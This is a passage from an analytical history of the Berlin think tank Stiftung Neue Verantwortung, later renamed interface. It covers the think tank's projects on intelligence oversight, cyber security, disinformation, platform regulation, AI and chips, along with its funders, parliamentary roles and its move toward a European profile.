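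But the Bundestag also received an expert opinion that the bill was largely constitutional and could serve as an international model.

The Independent Control Council began work in January 2022. It was the change closest to SNV's plan, a court-like body with a wider view of the BND's work, but the Constitutional Court had made such a change hard to avoid. Two years later Wetzling (2024), in *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf* ("why the Independent Control Council needs reform"), was still asking for an advocate, an effective complaints procedure and more transparency. The advocate, which depended more on persuasion, was still missing eight years after he proposed it. Others had also called for one set of rules, including Christian Schaller of the Berlin research institute SWP, who wanted a uniform surveillance law that disregarded nationality and location. SNV supplied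 detailed drafting for years, but it is hard to identify a clause that exists because of SNV.

### Cyber security

The cyber-security work began with a grant of $150,000 over 24 months, which the Hewlett Foundation gave SNV on 11 July 2016 for a Transatlantic Forum for Cyber Policy. The forum was meant to bring the United States and Germany, and through Germany the EU, closer together. Its members would map the issues where digital security and foreign policy overlap, establish where the two sides agreed and disagreed, and then identify steps towards a common framework. The grant also paid for building a network of people from government, business, universities and civil society.

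This was close to the format of the 2015 Transatlantic Digital Dialogue, so the area had roots in the European Digital Agenda even though its funding was new. The grant, $75,000 a year, was small for the aim. It might have covered one expert and some meetings, which is enough to build a network but very little for settling a dispute between governments.

Under Sven Herpig, the work extended to German policy. The Hewlett Foundation's later grants supported a "CyberSecurity Hub", and one covered Germany's cybersecurity architecture, the new problems that artificial intelligence creates for security policy, and the effects of IT-security rules on companies and their supply chains. Hewlett came to describe SNV as a core institution for European and transatlantic research on cybersecurity. Although Hewlett was justifying its own grant, the description does show that the purpose of its funding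 had changed from paying for a forum to sustaining an organisation.

Other funders paid for more practical work. In 2021, according to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, the German development agency GIZ gave €84,434 for cyber-security exercises, and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation gave €40,273 for work on how states respond to cyber operations. The donors listed for cyber security that year gave about €382,000 in total. The Hewlett Foundation gave €237,096 of this, partly as institutional funding, so the area still depended heavily on the donor whose first grant had started it five years earlier.

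### False news in the 2017 election

Donald Trump's election in November 2016 led SNV to its next subject, false stories on social media. Many people in Germany feared that such stories would distort the federal election of September 2017, and in May of that year SNV set up a research project on their influence. The American evidence was mixed. BuzzFeed had found that the 20 most successful false stories before the US vote reached more people on social media than the 20 most successful real ones, but the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow thought false stories had probably had little effect on the result.

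Alexander Sängerlaub ran the project, which SNV called "Measuring Fake News". The main study, *Fakten statt Fakes* ("facts instead of fakes"; Sängerlaub, Meier and Rühl, 2018), defined fake news as false or misleading information spread on purpose. It followed ten cases from the campaign and, as Sängerlaub later explained to the Bundestag, described how each story arose, how it spread and what people did to contain it.

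The main findings were out by November 2017. Sängerlaub (2017) wrote that false stories were almost always about domestic security or the refugee crisis and had a recognisable political slant. Poor journalism and political exploitation often reinforced each other. On social media, the false stories almost always reached more people than the corrections did.

SNV also commissioned a poll from the research company Kantar Public in the week after the election. In its report on the poll, DW, Germany's international broadcaster, wrote that voters' fear of fake news had far outpaced its actual effect, but Sängerlaub told DW that this account was incomplete.

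Ten cases are enough to show how a false story travels from a website to a politician's account and into a newspaper, but not how common such stories were, because the researchers picked them as examples. This selection also weakens the finding about corrections. A false story that somebody corrects quickly may never spread far enough for a researcher to notice it, so a collection of prominent cases would tend to contain the ones in which correction failed. The study is also better evidence of how false stories spread than of how they affected votes, since many people who see a false story already agree with it or scroll past.

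Sängerlaub told the Bundestag that very few cases were relevant to criminal law, and suggested considering ideas from press law, such as a duty to publish replies on social networks.

The area then shifted its focus from false stories to the platforms that carry them. In its accounts for 2019, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung called one of its subjects "Strengthening the Digital Public Sphere", and by 2021 it had added "and Platform Regulation". The Open Society Foundations funded the measurement of disinformation, while the Federal Agency for Civic Education, the federal culture commissioner and regional media regulators supported the wider work. Julian Jaursch argued that a new EU-level authority should enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, because several national agencies were competing for the job and might split it between them.

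### Data, work, civil society and energy

Aline Blankertz worked on the data economy, for which Luminate was the largest funder. According to *Schlagwort*, an index of articles about SNV on the German news site netzpolitik.org, competition authorities pay too little attention to data protection when one company buys another. Her study of merger control dealt with this weakness in competition law. If a company that makes its money from advertising buys a messaging service that collects little data and keeps it free, an authority that looks mainly at prices sees no harm, although users may now give up far more information. Blankertz wanted authorities to take this into account before legislators wrote new laws. SNV also proposed measures against "dark patterns", website designs that push people into consenting or buying.

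The work on the future of employment used scenarios to explore how robots and intelligent software might change the labour market. Scenarios can show a ministry which developments to prepare for, but not which are likely. By 2021 the Federal Ministry of Labour was paying SNV €82,210 to study more concrete questions, including whether testing and auditing AI systems is feasible.

The project area on digital civil society grew out of a partnership with the Bertelsmann Foundation on the common good in the digital age. In *Digitalisierung braucht Engagement* ("digitalisation needs commitment"), Beining, Müller-Eiselt and Wohlfarth (2017) argued that companies dominated the public debate about technology, while large charities mostly treated it as a tool for organising volunteers or publicity. Small internet-policy groups did much of the important work with little money. The paper recommended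 that charities develop a strategy, share what they learn and form alliances with these groups.

A longer report, *Digitalisierung braucht Zivilgesellschaft* ("digitalisation needs civil society"), followed from Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, PHINEO, Bertelsmann Stiftung and Robert Bosch Stiftung. It used desk research, interviews and expert comments to identify five tasks for non-profits, from providing internet access to protecting privacy. It found that charities took most readily to the tasks closest to their existing work, such as teaching digital skills, and less readily to building their own data projects. The method suits a first survey of the field, but not an estimate of how many organisations were falling behind.

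Energy had been one of SNV's themes since the time of its early fellows, and it continued as the "digital energy transition". In 2019 three non-profit funders gave €75,000 for it. The donor list for 2021 contains no money for energy. SNV may have finished the work or failed to find new funding.

### Artificial intelligence and semiconductors

SNV's work on artificial intelligence began with foreign policy. Scott, Heumann and Philippe Lorenz published their paper on AI and foreign policy in January 2018, and in 2019 the Foreign Office gave €94,162 for work on the subject. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, also funded this work as part of a €143,775 contribution that covered the digital public sphere as well. When SNV took this new subject to the Foreign Office, the ministry already knew its work from funding the Transatlantic Digital Dialogue.

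The 2019 list does not include semiconductors. By 2021 the Foreign Office had more than doubled its contribution, which SNV said funded work on AI and semiconductor supply chains. Dutch, Swedish and Finnish government bodies gave about another €73,000 for work on the geopolitics of technology supply chains. The subject obviously appealed to foreign ministries during a worldwide chip shortage, when a factory in Germany could stand idle because it lacked a part made in Asia.

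Open Philanthropy, an American funder, recommended a grant of €390,528, about $444,000, for data-driven reports on the movement of AI specialists and on the global microchip supply chain. It placed the grant under potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The connection is probably that developers of advanced AI need scarce specialists and large numbers of chips, so knowing where these come from helps show who can build such systems and where governments could intervene.

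Open Philanthropy gives no date for the grant, and SNV's donor lists for 2019 and 2021 do not include it. SNV may have spent it over several years, but it was larger than any contribution in those lists except the €394,500 that the Open Society Foundations gave in 2021. It also required different skills from the surveillance work. Heumann and Scott had compared statutes, whereas a report on talent flows requires collecting and analysing data on where thousands of people studied and now work. SNV was already finding money for such skills. In 2021 Stiftung Mercator helped to pay for an AI analysis unit, and the Labour Ministry's grant included data science.

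## How SNV came to be seen in German digital policy, 2016 to 2026

On 9 July 2016 the German technology news site heise online ran a report headed "Neue Berliner Denkfabrik will die Digitalisierung praktikabel machen" ("new Berlin think tank wants to make digitalisation practicable"). SNV was already eight years old, and *Die Welt* had announced it as a new think tank for young elites in July 2008. Two weeks after the heise report, *VDI nachrichten*, a weekly newspaper for engineers, ran a headline about a think tank connecting "digital society".

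Two such reports in two weeks suggest that SNV was courting technology journalists that summer, and the word "new" may have come from SNV. Either way, these journalists had probably taken little notice of SNV's years of fellows and associates, which they had no particular reason to follow.

Newspapers also printed articles by SNV's staff. Tobias Knobloch wrote about refugees and data in *Die Tageszeitung* in January 2016, and Julia Manske wrote there the next year about the hype over smart cities. In November 2017, in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Heumann set out five big digital tasks for the coalition that Christian Democrats, Liberals and Greens were trying to form. The talks collapsed later that month. According to Heumann's biography at the American-German Institute, *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *The Economist* have also published his articles or comments.

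Editors want guest articles to be timely and readable, and can't easily check whether the proposals in them would work. These articles are therefore good evidence that editors knew whom to ask, but they reveal little about whether ministries took the advice.

The news site netzpolitik.org, which reports on digital rights, covered SNV year after year. It reported on Aline Blankertz's study of merger control and SNV's proposals on dark patterns, and it mentioned SNV in its coverage of a draft IT-security law and of a plan to let the Federal Police hack back at attackers. Julian Jaursch wrote at least two guest articles for the site. One argued for a new EU authority over platforms, and a later one assessed the proposal that emerged after the German government had spent months arguing over which national body should enforce the EU's rules. Most of the articles the site has filed under SNV's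 name concern the intelligence services or platform regulation.

But netzpolitik.org is critical of surveillance, so its interest shows SNV's standing among people who already wanted tighter limits on the BND. It could also be critical of SNV's approach. In July 2014 it reported on a panel discussion that SNV apparently hosted, and its headline criticized the speakers for talking a lot about oversight but asking little about whether intelligence services were legitimate at all.

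This is a serious objection to the kind of work SNV does. If a think tank spends years improving the procedure for approving surveillance, it treats the surveillance as settled, and each improvement makes the practice easier to defend. Scott gave something like a reply later that year, arguing that most people want enforced limits on surveillance, not its abolition. That may be true, but it doesn't answer somebody who thinks the majority is wrong. SNV's better defence is that the Constitutional Court took a similar position in 2020, demanding clearer limits and fuller oversight.

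Other critics think German law restrains the BND too much. The *Financial Times* quoted Wetzling in a feature on the government's push to expand the service's powers. According to interface's summary of his comments, he warned against politicised comparisons with other European agencies and said that the BND had more leeway than the public debate suggested, but that the law needed comprehensive reform.

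### Invitations from parliament

Heumann sat on the Bundestag's Enquete commission on artificial intelligence, which began work in September 2018. Enquete commissions are expert commissions that prepare the Bundestag's decisions on large and important subjects. Unlike being quoted in the press, joining one as an outsider requires a nomination from politicians. Under an older text of the Bundestag's rules of procedure (*GO-BT*), parliament may set up a commission when it chooses and must do so if a quarter of its members ask. The parliamentary groups agree on the commission's members, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them. If the groups can't agree, they name members in proportion to their strength.

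Those rules recommend no more than nine members besides the MPs whom the groups send, but the AI commission had 19 outside experts and 19 MPs, according to SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018). Each group chose the experts it wanted. The Social Democrats' four were a robotics researcher, a trade unionist and two people from digital-policy associations.

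Heumann got his place through the Greens, who were then in opposition. He appears under their name in the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), which lists the members of the commission's six working groups. He was deputy to the MP Tabea Rößner in two of them, on AI and the state and on AI and the media. The Greens had one full seat in each working group and gave each to an MP, so his being a deputy is little indication of his standing.

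His membership is therefore evidence that one party valued his expertise, though the phrase "member of the German Parliament's Expert Commission" may suggest more than that in a biography. Wetzling also had a Green connection. While leading SNV's Privacy Project, he wrote a study for the Green-affiliated Heinrich Böll Foundation, *Aufklärung ohne Aufsicht?* ("intelligence without oversight?"), on how well Germany controlled its intelligence services. It would be a stretch to call SNV a Green think tank on this basis, since the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats, paid for some of SNV's cyber-security work, and the Social Democrats had wanted several of the same BND reforms.

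Heumann's work on the commission was much like what he had done at SNV since 2013. In *Nationale KI-Strategien in EU und USA*, a set of slides for the other members, he compared American and European AI strategies, covering France, Finland and Britain in detail, and asked where the commission should position itself. He attributed the American lead partly to companies such as Google and Amazon, which combined huge amounts of data with technical knowledge, uses for AI and money to invest.

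Bundestag committees also asked SNV's specialists for advice. On 10 April 2019 the committee on the digital agenda discussed how democracies could withstand disinformation before the European election. In *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch*, Sängerlaub (2019) answered the committee's written questions, including one on how far better media literacy would help.

Wetzling's case is stronger because the interior committee heard him in February 2021, more than four years after he testified on the previous BND reform. The experts listed in the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 120. Sitzung* (2021) include six professors, a lawyer in private practice, Klaus Landefeld of the internet industry association eco, and Wetzling. In his written statement, he drew on good laws and oversight practice from other countries and referred the committee to two longer texts he had co-written the year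 before.

One of these was SNV's reply to the government's formal consultation on the bill. In *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Verbändebeteiligung zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes*, Wetzling and Vieth (2020) objected that the new overseers lacked powers needed to check legality and would have to follow a cumbersome procedure when they found a fault. Taking part in a consultation is less of a distinction than speaking at a hearing, because governments use consultations to collect comments from many organisations at once.

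### Who called SNV a leading think tank

Conference organisers and funders described SNV in stronger terms than journalists or MPs did. Heumann's World Policy Conference biography says he shaped SNV into "the leading think tank" for technology policy in Germany, though speakers or their employers usually supply such texts. Stiftung Mercator's *Stefan Heumann leitet künftig die neue Agora Digitale Transformation* (2022) credits him with building SNV into a leading digital-policy think tank in Europe, a claim that covers a larger area but leaves room for other leading think tanks. In a grant of March 2022, the Hewlett Foundation wrote that SNV had one of Germany's leading cybersecurity programmes.

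None of the three compared SNV with other organisations, and all had a reason to describe it favourably. Mercator was announcing that it had hired Heumann. Hewlett was explaining why it was giving SNV another $500,000, and it used the same wording for a second grant, which makes it look more like a standard description than a fresh assessment. Both foundations had funded SNV for years.

Funders' decisions are better evidence of how they saw SNV than their descriptions of it. The Hewlett Foundation's staff could see what their first grant of 2016 had produced, and they continued to fund SNV. The foundation later added 27 months of general operating support, which was not tied to the cyber-security work. It would have had little reason to do so if it had doubted the organisation.

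The claim to be *the* leading German think tank may also be true without being very impressive. SNV had moved into technology policy because it saw no comparable organisation there. If it was right about that in 2015, it could lead the field for some time by doing competent work and staying in it.

A harder test is whether people used SNV's work when they had neither paid for it nor hired its author. SNV passes this test on intelligence oversight, since the interior committee heard Wetzling on two successive reforms and journalists kept reporting on his proposals. Jaursch was a regular voice on platform policy by the early 2020s. The evidence of SNV's influence relies more on Hewlett in cyber security, and on a seat that came from one parliamentary group in AI.

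### Agora Digitale Transformation

The press release in which Mercator praised SNV also announced that SNV was losing Heumann. Mercator had founded Agora Digitale Transformation, a non-profit think tank for digital policy, and he was to run it from 1 January 2023. (In a later release Stiftung Mercator wrote that he had headed it since October 2022, but that was the month of the announcement, so January is more likely.)

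Mercator committed about €8.6 million over the first five years, or roughly €1.7 million a year. SNV had never had that kind of security, and its whole budget in 2021 was less than €2.5 million. The appointment is a much better testimonial for Heumann than the word "leading", because a foundation committing that much money has a lot to lose if it picks the wrong director.

Mercator saw enough need to build another think tank, which gives a more mixed picture of SNV. Over the previous year, its staff had held about 100 conversations with people in politics, administration, business, research and civil society. They concluded that knowledge was not reaching the right places, that people overlooked connections between subjects, and that Germany and Europe had no vision or overall strategy for digital change. Seven years earlier, in 2015, SNV had set out to become, in interface's later words,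 the "go-to place" for policymakers on information technology, and in 2016 it had named Mercator among its main donors.

The interviews don't prove that SNV had failed. Mercator was preparing to found a new organization, so it was likely to find a need for one. It also wanted to repeat the model of Agora Energiewende and Agora Verkehrswende, its think tanks for energy and transport. SNV had fewer than 20 staff in most years, too few to inform every ministry in Berlin. The first finding also suggests that useful knowledge existed but officials weren't getting it or weren't reading it, for which the ministries share the blame.

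The finding about overlooked connections fits SNV more closely. SNV had built its reputation on specialists who each followed one subject for years. That made Wetzling useful on search terms and log files, but such an organisation does not naturally produce a national digital strategy. SNV was good at telling the government what was wrong with a bill, but Mercator wanted somebody to work out what the government should aim for before there was a bill. Carla Hustedt, who ran Mercator's digital programme, complained that the state confined itself too much to individual projects for limiting damage.

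Agora also got a council of people from politics, science, business and civil society, chaired by Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former justice minister. The council was to meet three or four times a year to discuss project ideas and results, but not to decide on projects. SNV already sought such advice through its workshops, so the secure funding and broader remit were newer than the method. One of the council's first two subjects, democratic debate online, overlapped with work that Mercator had paid SNV to do in 2019.

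The split seems to have been friendly. Heumann stayed connected to SNV through its advisory board, which also includes Wolfgang Rohe, who headed Mercator's management when it hired Heumann. But SNV lost the person outsiders most often credited with its digital work, and it now had to share its field with a better-secured organisation that he led.

### A European name

On 31 January 2024 Stiftung Neue Verantwortung announced that it would change its name to interface within a few months. It said that it wanted to become a full European think tank because no country could deal with the challenges of technology alone, and that its growing community abroad needed a name it could pronounce. SNV promised that its experts would go on taking part in German debates.

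The first reason is convincing because some of SNV's main subjects had already moved beyond national policy. Jaursch's writing on who should supervise platforms in Germany concerned the enforcement of an EU law, and no German ministry could decide on semiconductor supply chains by itself. Funders also supported SNV's shift towards Europe. Hewlett described its general operating grant as support for an organisation trying to gain influence throughout the European Union.

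The new name also dropped the word "Stiftung", which had always needed explaining, though SNV did not give this as a reason for the change. SNV gave up a name that German officials and journalists had taken about eight years to associate with technology policy. "interface" is an ordinary English word, so a person who half remembers it will have trouble finding the organisation in a search engine. Interface still dates its work as a think tank from 2014, so it did not present itself as new a third time.

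SNV's standing in Germany did not automatically carry over to Brussels. SNV had few rivals when it entered the field in Berlin, and its old offices were a short walk from the Bundestag. In Brussels, interface has to compete with established think tanks and with company lobbyists who have far more money. It plans to keep its headquarters in Berlin and build a team across the continent. It says demand from governments has risen dramatically over ten years, without giving figures, and that technologists can earn ten times as much in private companies as in the public sector. If that is even roughly right, governments will continue to need outside expertise, but interface will also have trouble hiring technologists.

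In March 2026 interface had five programmes: cybersecurity, platform regulation, AI governance, the global chip industry, and digital rights and government surveillance. All of them continued subjects that SNV had taken up by 2021. Anna Wohlfarth was executive director and the only member of the management board. The ten-member advisory board included Scott, Heumann and Rohe. Landefeld, who had testified alongside Wetzling in 2021, was also a member, as was Christian Bär of the software company DATEV. interface does not accept money from companies that its work directly affects, but it can take advice from them.
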